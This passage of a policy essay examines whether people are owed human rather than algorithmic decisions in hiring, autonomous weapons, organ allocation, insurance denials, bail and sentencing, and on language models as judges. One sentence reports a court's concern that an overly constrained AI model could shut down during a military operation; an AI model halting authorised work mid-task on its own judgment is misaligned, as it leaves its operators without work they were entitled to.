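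Later evidence supports some of this. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals. Those who received AI recommendations were no more likely to follow them when the system was fair than when it was biased, and the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The research on judges suggests that Green was too pessimistic about whether people can resist a machine's advice. But his main point still holds, because a government can use an overseer as an excuse whenever nobody checks what the overseer does.

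Outside a laboratory, it is hard to show that a program unduly swayed a reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and in hiring people disagree about what is fair. It is easier to check a reviewer's working conditions, such as how many files she receives and whether she can open them. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) similarly urges policymakers to regulate the whole system of human and machine rather than just add a human.

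A poorly defined right could leave people worse off. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a recruiter plays a real part in each rejection. If courts accepted 58 seconds of a recruiter's time as a real part, the employer would have fewer duties to applicants than if it had openly let the program decide.

### Exclusion, opt-out and review compared

The choice between banning machine decisions, letting people opt out and letting people appeal also affects how much attention each person gets. Suppose the firm's program would reject 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants, one applicant in ten would opt out if allowed, and 90 of those rejected would ask for a review. Reading an application carefully takes ten minutes.

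| | Exclusion | Opt-out | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 333 hours | 33 hours | 15 hours |
| Who waits | Everyone | Those who ask for a human | Those wrongly rejected, until someone corrects it |
| Who gets a human | Everyone | Those who know about the program and ask in advance | Those who complain |

Exclusion, a ban on machine decisions, is the only form that helps people who don't know their rights. But it also gives the firm the most reason to hurry, and 2,000 hasty readings may help applicants less than 90 careful ones. A ban therefore needs a limit on reviewers' workloads, or they may do little more than sign off on what the machine recommends.

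An opt-out costs less, but choosing it can be risky. If the program answers in a day and a recruiter takes two months, an applicant who needs work has little choice but to use the program. The employer might also suspect that people who opt out have something to hide, unless recruiters don't know who they are.

Review costs little mainly because few people ask for it. American health insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals by private Medicare plans, and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Out of 1,000 refusals, that is 115 appeals and about 93 successes. If only a fifth of the other 885 refusals were also wrong, patients went without 177 approvals they should have had.

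Humans made many of these refusals, so the figures don't show how often machines err. A high success rate among the few who appeal is also weak evidence about people who never do. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* likewise found in 2025 that appeals were still rare, with success rates of 67%, 47% and 43% in three types of insurance.

A 2026 Washington State law, described by the Social Science Research Council, takes a different approach. It requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit. Patients do not have to request the review, and approvals do not need one. This seems better than waiting for appeals when approving one applicant takes nothing from another, provided that the physician has more than a minute for each case.

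### Choosing a machine

A person might also want to give up the right. If officials in a town are known to turn down people with foreign surnames for housing assistance, an applicant with such a surname may reasonably prefer to have a program decide. *Man and machine* cites a study of sentencing in which judges who departed from an algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Some job applicants likewise choose an AI interviewer when employers offer one.

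The right to a human decision exists to protect people, so it should not force someone to face officials who are prejudiced against her. But her choice between an official and a program has to be free, and it isn't if the wait for an official is six months longer. She also needs to know how the program works, because a program trained on the same officials' past decisions may have learned their prejudice.

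An applicant who gives up a human decision isn't automatically entitled to a machine's. The town may not have a program, and its first duty is to provide officials who treat her fairly. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. This is a version of the better-decision argument. If the duty applied regardless of what applicants wanted, it would override the wishes of those who preferred a human.

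Her choice also affects other people. If everyone who can understand the program avoids the prejudiced officials, the people still dealing with them may be those least able to complain. This justifies investigating the officials, but hardly justifies making her stay with them.

The case for waiver is weaker when the public has its own interest in who decides. In US federal courts, a defendant who wants to give up a jury needs the agreement of both the prosecutor and the judge. A legislature could apply the same rule to giving up a human judge, so that a defendant could ask for a program to decide the case but could not insist on it. In housing assistance, the main interest is the applicant's, so her free choice should normally be enough.

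## Decisions about life

Decisions about life, the gravest of the five, vary widely. A soldier or an autonomous weapon can select someone to kill. A hospital can withhold or end life-sustaining treatment, and an insurer can refuse to pay for it. When there are too few livers or intensive care beds, someone has to rank the people who need them. A safety device, such as an airbag or an implanted defibrillator, can activate or fail to activate.

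A person may die in any of these cases, so the stakes test covers them all. Each of the other tests covers only some of them, and not always the same ones.

| Decision | Is it a personal judgment? | Does it involve discretion? | Should someone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing in war | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, though not to the dead |
| Ending life support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing to pay for treatment | Yes | Usually not, in the strict sense | Yes |
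| Ranking patients for organs | Yes, of their prospects | No | For the formula more than for each result |
| Operating a safety device | No | No | For the design only |

Ranking patients for organ transplants is an awkward case for the view that a human should decide whenever the stakes are high and the decision involves judging a person. A formula that estimates how soon a patient will die assesses that patient's prospects, so this view requires a human decision. But most people accept the formula.

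### Death at a machine's choice

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. A drone might circle a battlefield for hours, compare what its cameras detect with a description of enemy fighters, and fire when it finds a match. People wrote the description and launched the drone, but nobody decided to kill the particular man it hits.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN expert on unlawful killings, separated two questions about autonomous weapons (Heyns, 2017). The first is whether they can follow the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. The second is whether machines should have the power of life and death even if they can follow those laws.

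The dignity argument is an answer to the second question. On one version, only someone who can understand what a life is worth may decide to end it, so a machine that kills a man because he matches a pattern treats him as an object. On another version, only human reflection can justify a killing.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, find a weakness in both versions. If programmers program a weapon to attack only lawful targets, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from a soldier's. A soldier may also fire at coordinates from a distant command center without seeing anyone. Some writers reply that soldiers can feel compassion, but soldiers can also feel anger and want revenge.

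Shany and Shereshevsky start instead from the fact that the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but do not oblige them to. They retell a Spanish Civil War story of George Orwell's that the philosopher Michael Walzer made well known. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because of the trousers, whereas an autonomous weapon would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky think people lose something important when nobody can hold back, even if machines obey the law better than soldiers do.

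Engineers could try to program mercy into weapons. Shany (2024), in *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?*, notes that they could, for example, forbid a weapon to use lethal force against children. That would be a good rule, but enemy soldiers would soon exploit a rule to spare half-dressed men by undressing. Rules also settle cases in advance, while Shany and Shereshevsky value a soldier's freedom to respond to unforeseen circumstances, even for reasons the soldier cannot explain.

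This makes their argument quite different from the one about answerability. Orwell would have struggled to explain to the next man he shot why the man with the trousers deserved to live. A judge who freed one burglar and jailed another for a similar reason would be acting arbitrarily. If Shany and Shereshevsky are right, people should decide whether to kill partly because people can depart from the rules, whereas Tasioulas wants judges who are committed to following the law.

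Unlike the combined test, their argument explains the objection to landmines, because a mine leaves no one able to spare the person who steps on it. The argument doesn't cover the defibrillator, since withholding a shock from a dying patient would not be mercy.

A right to a human decision in war would give the person in danger something fairly modest, a guarantee that somebody is in a position to spare them. Orwell's runner had no right to live through the morning, only a chance that the man aiming at him would decide not to shoot. The right to seek a pardon from a death sentence is similar, since nobody is entitled to receive one.

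### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

The main reply is that a machine might kill fewer civilians. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that human control may become unnecessary for obeying the laws of war, or even make this harder. Shany notes that machines do not get tired or frustrated. Since no soldier's life is at risk, a commander could also program a weapon to hold its fire until someone shoots at it, or to check each target twice. Shany adds that machines should be compared with real soldiers, who make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes. Some scholars think armies may one day have a legal duty to use autonomous weapons if these protect civilians better.

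The two sides are mostly concerned with different people. Civilians are never lawful targets, so the mercy that Shany and Shereshevsky describe mainly benefits enemy soldiers. Suppose soldiers meet 1,000 enemy fighters they may lawfully kill. They spare 20 and kill the rest, but also kill 60 civilians by mistake. Autonomous weapons would have killed all 1,000 fighters but only 20 civilians.

| | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Total |
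|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 980 | 60 | 1,040 |
| Autonomous weapons | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |
| Weapons with a human veto | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

Choosing the soldiers over the autonomous weapons is hard to defend. The soldiers kill 40 more civilians, who have a legal right not to be attacked, and spare 20 fighters, who do not.

The last row shows a third possibility, in which the weapon selects the targets and a person can call off any attack but cannot order one that the weapon has ruled out. If that person would spare the same 20 fighters, the army gets the machine's accuracy and keeps the chance of mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky would accept this arrangement, because they define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene while the weapon is engaging a target.

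In practice the veto might matter much less. An operator with three seconds per target will rarely use it, even without automation bias. Shany warns that human control over military AI is already becoming nominal in some systems. A veto also slows the weapon down, which could be fatal against incoming missiles. The US Navy's Aegis system intercepts missiles automatically for that reason. Because it targets missiles rather than people, it is closer to a safety device than to a drone hunting soldiers.

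The right to a human decision is also hard to apply to ordinary warfare, because an artillery crew that shells a trench ten miles away does not weigh the case of anyone in it. If the right required someone to weigh the case of each person killed in war, most artillery fire and bombing would violate it, and few of its defenders want to go that far. They can require that a person choose each attack and be able to stop it, but that person would not have to weigh each person's case as a judge weighs a defendant's.

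### The Geneva talks and the Anthropic dispute

The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in its 2018 commentary on the right to life that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It said states should not develop and use them unless their use is shown to respect the right to life and other international law. Shany, who was a member of the committee at the time, calls this a moratorium, not an outright ban. He thinks future weapons could meet the condition with good evidence and strong safeguards. But the committee did not explain how a machine could make up for a lack of compassion, so it is unclear what evidence would be enough.

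The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a clearer rule in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people or inherently lack meaningful human control. A rule about targets is easier to apply than one about compassion, though a missile that homes in on a radar station can still kill the people working there. Shany points out that the ICRC avoided the hardest question, which is what to do if machines turn out to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

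Governments have not agreed to any of this. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. At a week-long conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a set of rules. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout, and the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. At 4:30 a.m. on November 21, negotiators announced that countries would "elaborate" an instrument and that a group of experts would report back in 2028.

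The decision does not mention a binding treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called it a significant achievement but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Activists told the same reporter that armies had already used drones that strike independently, but only in a few cases. Most countries supported work toward a treaty, so the outcome reflects the consensus rule and the interests of a few military powers more than any general view of the moral question.

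NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, who called life-and-death decisions by algorithm "a moral red line" that better technology could not remove. She also insisted that the commander remains accountable. The two statements are compatible, but if a commander answers for every attack by an autonomous weapon, her objection to letting the weapon choose must rest on more than accountability.

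A separate dispute in the United States concerned whether an AI company may restrict how the government uses its model. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March he declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk.

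A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation. Anthropic then asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

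Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that AI is not yet reliable enough for them. This addresses Heyns's question about whether machines can do the job, and the objection would no longer hold once they could. It is not an argument that people have a right to have a human decide whether to kill them. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument would apply even to a perfectly reliable weapon.

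### Ranking patients for a liver

Doctors have let formulas rank patients for transplants for decades. Since 2002 the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a score called MELD, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months. The original version combined three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin rises as the liver fails, creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 19. If her creatinine rises to 2, her score rises to 22, and she moves ahead of similar patients who score 20 or 21.

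People accept this partly because the patients are competing. When Orwell spared the runner, he took nothing from another man who wanted to be spared. A doctor who moves one patient up the list out of pity takes a liver from someone the doctor has never met, who may be sicker. The formula also ignores income and churchgoing, which the Seattle committee considered.

Publishing the formula also lets outsiders find its faults. Creatinine depends partly on muscle, so the original score tended to understate how ill women were, and women were more likely than men to die waiting. The version in use since 2023 adds 1.33 points for women, among other changes. This is the kind of correction Huq recommends, because it helps every woman on the list at once. A committee with the same bias would have been harder to correct.

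A formula still contains moral choices. Britain's liver score, introduced in 2018, counts only the first five years of benefit from a transplant, which critics think is unfair to younger patients. The doctors and officials who chose five years can defend that choice in public, and patients can campaign to change it. Neither would be possible if a hospital used a secret model, even if it predicted survival slightly better.

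Humans also play a large part in the process. A hospital committee decides whether a patient joins the American waiting list, surgeons can turn down a liver for their patient, and doctors can ask a review board for a different score when the blood tests understate the danger. So the acceptance of MELD shows that people will let a published rule settle the order of a list, but not that they would let a program decide who belongs on it.

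Ranking patients for ventilators in an emergency is harder to accept, because it may mean taking a machine away from someone already using it. New York's 2015 guidelines for a severe flu pandemic recommend a clinical score, with reassessments after 48 and 120 hours and a lottery between patients of equal priority. A triage officer or committee makes the final decision instead of the patient's own doctor, so that the doctor can remain loyal to the patient.

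This is a problem for arguments like Susienka's, which depend on the duties a doctor owes to a patient. The guidelines take the decision away from the doctor who has those duties because loyalty to one patient would distort a choice among many. Giving the decision to a program would go only one step further. Still, when the program's decision means removing a ventilator from a man who needs it, there is a good case for having the officer confirm it and tell his family why.

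### Ending life support

Hospitals also end treatment when no other patient needs the equipment. Suppose a program estimates that an unconscious man has a 3% chance of leaving the hospital alive, and then switches off his ventilator. Most people would find this much worse than using a formula to allocate livers, even if the program used the same kinds of blood tests as MELD and its estimate was better than any doctor's.

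Part of the reason is that nobody could check the program's mistakes. If 200 patients each have a 3% chance of survival and the hospital keeps treating them, about six will survive. If the program switches off all 200 ventilators, every patient will die and the estimate will look too optimistic. Doctors create the same problem when they stop treatment because they expect a patient to die, so this is a reason to be cautious about predictions by people as well as machines.

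Even a perfect prediction is not enough to decide what to do. One patient would want every treatment for a 3% chance of going home, while another would refuse months on a ventilator for a 30% chance. The decision belongs to the patient first. If he can't decide, doctors and relatives have to work out what he would have wanted or what is best for him, and if they disagree, a court may have to decide.

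The better-decision argument also applies here, though uncomfortably. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies in which relatives predicted which treatments a patient would want, and found that the relatives were right only 68% of the time. A program that had read the patient's emails and medical records might do better, which is a strong reason to consult it if the aim is to follow the patient's wishes.

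But the program's estimate can help a wife decide for her husband without replacing her, because she does more than guess his preferences. She can ask the doctors what they are unsure about, notice that he would care about a grandchild's birth next month, and live with the decision afterward. He may also have trusted her to decide, knowing that she might get it wrong.

### When an insurer refuses to pay

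An insurer's refusal to pay for treatment can have the same result as ending the treatment, if the patient can't afford it otherwise. Susienka adds that someone who understands what the refusal means for the patient should both make the decision and tell the patient about it. Insurers' decisions differ from the ranking of patients for livers. The insurer has a limited budget, but no identifiable patient loses a place when it approves a claim, and the insurer saves money by refusing.

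American legislators have passed several laws on these refusals:

- California has since January 2025 allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.
- Texas has since September 2025 barred reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly".
- Maryland has since October 2025 forbidden AI tools to deny, delay or modify care.
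- Arizona has since July 2026 required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent medical judgment.

Washington State's 2026 law belongs to the same group and also requires a physician's review. Federal rules require private Medicare plans to have a qualified health professional review a refusal on medical grounds before issuing it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

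Whether these laws apply depends mostly on the kind of judgment involved. They apply when an insurer decides that a patient doesn't medically need something, whether that is a cheap scan or a heart operation. A program may still reject a claim because the customer's policy has expired. The stakes test would let a program refuse the scan, while these laws require a professional to make either refusal. The laws' approach is easier to administer because the insurer doesn't have to predict which refusals will be fatal.

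The laws do not guarantee that anyone thinks about the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that these reviews took place after treatment and did not result in any denials of care. At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, whereas ten minutes per review would require 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work by about 145 doctors. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment is a better safeguard than a doctor's signature, provided regulators check how long the reviews take.

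### Which form of the right fits each decision

Decisions about life therefore fall into several categories. The stakes are the same, but the decisions differ in whether anyone could show mercy, whether patients are competing with each other, and whether the person affected can take part. These differences also determine which form of the right to a human decision makes sense.

Only a ban can protect people from autonomous weapons, because a soldier in a trench cannot opt out of an attack he doesn't know about, and a review after his death comes too late to help him. The ban should cover weapons that attack people when no human is able to call off the attack, but it need not cover systems that only shoot down missiles. The case for a ban would be weaker if such weapons saved a great many civilians and a human veto could not work fast enough.

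Letting patients opt out of the formula that allocates organs would be unfair, because a patient who could ask for a sympathetic doctor instead would be competing for the same liver under different rules. Patients should instead have a right to review by a person, who can correct a wrong blood test or consider a condition that the formula misses. For insurance refusals, review should happen automatically and before the refusal takes effect, because very sick people often can't appeal.

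A program should not end life support on its own authority. Shany's proposal for a new human right would keep that rule even when the patient agrees to let an algorithm decide. This seems too strict when a woman has written, while healthy, that doctors should stop treatment if a particular program puts her chance of waking up below 1%. Doctors already follow advance instructions that refer to a diagnosis or a test result, and hers differ only in naming a program. The decision would be her own, though someone should still check that she meant it and that the program is working.

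## Imprisonment

Nearly everyone who accepts a right to a human decision applies it to prison sentences, but not always for the same reason. A typical prison sentence meets every test for which decisions the right should cover, from high stakes to answerability. Someone could reject most of the arguments for the right and still want a human judge, so the agreement does not show which argument is correct.

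Imprisonment involves several decisions, however, and only some of them meet every test.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Does it assign blame? | Can anyone check the answer later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Whether the defendant will return to court and commit no crime | No | Only if the defendant goes free |
| Verdict | Whether the defendant committed the crime | Yes | Occasionally, when new evidence appears |
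| Sentence | What punishment to impose | Yes | No |
| Parole | Whether the prisoner can safely leave early | Mostly not | Only if the prisoner gets out |

Programs could perhaps decide bail and parole if people are owed a human decision because the decision assigns blame. But if the reason is that their liberty is at stake, humans should make all four decisions, since a defendant may spend months in jail waiting for trial.

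### Predicting who will come back

The better-decision argument is strongest for bail, because courts have records of how millions of released defendants behaved. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, about 758,000 of which had led to a bail decision. The program used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

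Comparing the program with the judges was hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers could still make the comparison because strict and lenient judges heard similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge released 80. The program could pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Since all 90 had been released, the researchers knew how the remaining 80 had behaved and could compare them with the strict judge's 80.

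In one simulation, the program cut crime by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly meant missing a court date. These large gains depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. Some judges may also have had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home.

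Later trials of a simpler score in real courts were less encouraging. In a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges were no more accurate when they saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that dozens of American jurisdictions calculate from a defendant's age and criminal history. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, estimated that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, the judge required cash in 238 and the PSA would have required it in 344. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

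In Utah, the judges were harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 52.7% of cases where judges did not see the PSA's recommendation, they required cash bail although the PSA recommended release without it. When judges saw the recommendation, the figure was 46.1%. So whether a program would jail more people than judges do depends on the local judges and on how each place turns the scores into recommendations.

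Utah's procedure also shows how little a human decision can involve. Judges made the first bail decision online, using the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal record they chose to look up. The defendant was absent and had no chance to comment, and no lawyer spoke.

Imai and colleagues have a more basic objection to risk scores, which is that a score estimates how likely someone is to offend after release, not how much bail or detention would change that. Two defendants who each have a 40% risk get the same score, even if cash bail would cut one's risk to 10% and not change the other's. A better program could estimate these effects, but someone would still have to decide how bad it is to jail a person who would have done nothing wrong.

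Human judges can also be cautious for the wrong reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct before trial changed little. Tasioulas wants judges to answer to the person they are judging, but these judges were answering to voters.

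A program could reasonably release defendants on its own, much as Norway's immigration directorate automates approvals. Pretrial detention is different because the person being locked up has not been convicted by any court, so a human should decide whether to order it, after hearing from the defendant.

Parole boards make a similar prediction about people whom a court has already sentenced. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled that three prisoners should have had oral hearings. Lord Reed explained that a hearing helps the board decide well and also respects the prisoner's interest in taking part, so the board may owe him one even if it is unlikely to release him. A program could interview a prisoner and lower his risk score from 60% to 55%, but that may not satisfy him if he wants to convince somebody that he has changed.

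### The Loomis case

American courts also use risk scores in sentencing. The leading case is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), from the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, though the judge could still consider them when choosing the sentence.

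The judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares an offender's record and interview answers with data about other offenders. It rates the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of a violent crime, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The company that made COMPAS kept the formula secret, so Loomis could check the facts it used, such as his 12 previous arrests, but not how it combined them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

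*Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making* (Noto La Diega, 2018) overstates the role of the COMPAS result by giving it as the reason for Loomis's harsh sentence. The judge later said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the scores, and he had also given more weight to the prosecution's account of the shooting than to Loomis's.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with such scores. Judges may use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the terms of probation, and to help assess whether someone would be safe under supervision in the community, though a score may not be the deciding factor in that assessment. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report that gives them COMPAS scores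 must include a warning about the tool's secrecy and possible racial bias.

One of the court's reasons was that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. If a score decided the sentence, the offender might not receive an individual judgment. This is the same difficulty as with the 100 people of whom 60 reoffend, and a judge who predicts from experience faces it too. The court's better reason was that sentences serve purposes other than preventing new crimes. A forecast of what Loomis might do next does not show how much punishment he deserves for what he did. This objection applies to using risk scores to set punishment, but it would not apply to a program that assessed blame.

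The court's limits are also hard to apply. When two burglars would both normally go to prison, the court allows a judge to give one of them probation because of a low score. If the other has a high score and goes to prison, the scores have in effect decided which of them is imprisoned. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to clarify that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes Christopher Slobogin, who expected that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

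Loomis did receive a human decision. A judge who could have ignored the scores weighed his case and explained the sentence. Loomis complained mainly that he could not examine the evidence against him, and a right to a human decision would not have let him do so.

### Language models as judges

A language model, unlike COMPAS, can read the arguments in a case and write a judgment. Noto La Diega argued in 2018 that algorithms could not interpret the law as judges do, because even seemingly easy cases involve discretion. More recent experiments suggest that models can apply legal rules very consistently, perhaps more consistently than people want judges to apply them.

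In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A military commander had helped an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be convicted without having directed his help specifically toward the crimes. An earlier ruling supported his conviction in some versions of the case and reversal in others. In each version, the commander was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the court.

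GPT-4o tended to follow the earlier ruling, and the commander's character made no significant difference to its decisions. The judges gave the ruling little weight but were more lenient toward the remorseful commander. When the ruling supported the remorseful commander's conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. Telling the model to take sympathy into account did not make it more lenient toward him.

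None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. This is a problem for anyone who prefers human judges on the grounds that their reasons are supposed to produce their decisions. In three cases the judge's reasoning even pointed to the opposite result, though the judges had only an hour to decide.

The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes a draft of the study that called the judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength", because they can depart from rules that would lead to bad results. The draft also reported that GPT-4o decided much as law students had, and presented this as a sign that the model was worse than professional judges. That inference is weak, since experience can teach judges bad habits as well as good judgment.

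Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a more ordinary case, about a car accident. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. Under Nebraska law the injured woman would receive $750,000 for harms such as pain and suffering, while Kansas law capped this at $250,000. GPT-5 chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct in all 200 runs, whereas 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy for either side had no significant effect on the model or the judges.

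The judges seem to have disliked the cap, applying it in 31% of cases when the designers thought the law required it in 46%. But some judges had to apply a flexible standard that arguably let them choose the other state, so Posner and Saran doubt that every departure was an error.

Both experiments had an answer that the designers could treat as correct, and neither involved choosing a punishment. There is usually no such correct answer when sentencing someone for burglary. Wisconsin judges must also consider the offender's character at sentencing, so a model that ignored remorse could be leaving out something the law requires judges to weigh.

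A language model can be biased even if sympathy does not affect its decisions. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) examined the sentences that language models gave in cases under Chinese law, and looked for links between sentence length and details that should not affect it. For the model GLM-4, one set of tests found significant links for 9 of 25 such details, when chance alone would produce two or three.

### Why people value juries

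People often value jury trials for reasons other than accuracy. In a study published in 1966, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries had heard. The judge and jury agreed in about 78% of the cases. The jury was more lenient in 19%, and the judge was more lenient in 3%. These figures do not show who was right more often.

Juries are valuable apart from their accuracy, partly because they let ordinary citizens restrain the state. An American jury can acquit someone who plainly broke an unjust law, and the prosecution cannot appeal. Replacing the jury with a program would take that power away from citizens even if the program were more accurate, but so would replacing it with a human judge. The value of juries is therefore only partly an argument for human decisions.

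Juries also fit poorly with Tasioulas's idea of answerability, because in many countries jurors give no reasons and nobody can call on them to defend the verdict. The European Court of Human Rights accepted verdicts without reasons in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), as long as the defendant can understand the verdict from the rest of the trial. If a jury's verdict is more valuable than a program's, role reversibility may explain why better than answerability does.

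A procedure can be valuable without being a human right. The Netherlands has no juries, and few people think this makes every Dutch trial unjust. The US Constitution generally guarantees a jury only when the offense carries more than six months in prison, and most American defendants plead guilty, as Loomis did. For those who plead guilty, a right to a human verdict matters less than having a human judge consider the plea and the sentence.

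### Laws that require a human

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) applies the same rule to criminal justice decisions about pretrial detention, prosecution, verdicts, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. The responsible official must make each decision, and none may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

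"Involvement" alone might require only a signature. The statute sets a stronger requirement, that the official *make* the decision, but it does not specify how much of the file she must read or whether she must explain why she followed a program's advice. People can challenge the use of an AI recommendation only in ways the law already permits. A defendant who would prefer a program cannot opt out, so the statute is a form of exclusion.

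The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Authorized Use of Artificial Intelligence in Virginia’s Judicial System* extends the ban on decisions made without a human to the whole court system, which on its face includes civil claims and traffic cases. A uniform rule is easy to follow, but it applies the same requirement to a contested parking ticket as to a murder trial.

Courts elsewhere have taken similar positions. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must not replace judges however far the technology advances. Like Weizenbaum's argument, this position does not depend on machines' present limits. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling by a judge who had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical costs. It found no violation of due process because the judge had reached his own decision before consulting ChatGPT, but it held that AI could not replace a judge's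 reasoning. The distinction is sensible, although outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a judge decided before consulting the AI.

### Fines, immigration detention and prison discipline

A small fine can involve blame without threatening anyone's liberty. Britain's Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 lets adults in England and Wales who plead guilty online to certain minor offenses that do not carry prison sentences agree to have a computer convict them and impose a fixed penalty. The government suggested starting with offenses such as traveling without a train ticket and fishing without a license. This seems acceptable, since nobody has to assess disputed evidence or choose a punishment, and anyone who wants a human can refuse the automatic procedure.

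The case for a human decision is much stronger if an unpaid fine could lead to prison. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a court must ask why someone has not paid before imprisoning them. A person who refuses to pay deserves different treatment from one who has lost her job, and a judge should hear the person's explanation before deciding.

Immigration detention is officially not a punishment, but it can last for months. From about 2013, US immigration officers used a program that recommended whether to detain or release people facing deportation. In 2017 the government changed the program so that it no longer recommended release. According to a lawsuit in New York, the share of people the local office released, among those it considered low-risk, fell from about 47% to 3%. Officers could still overrule the program, so having a human make the final decision was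 not enough to protect these people.

A foreigner in immigration detention can base a claim to a human decision on her loss of liberty and her interest in having someone answer for it. Arguments based on blame or shared citizenship give her claim little support. The person who answers for her detention should be independent of the immigration service, hear her case and be able to release her.

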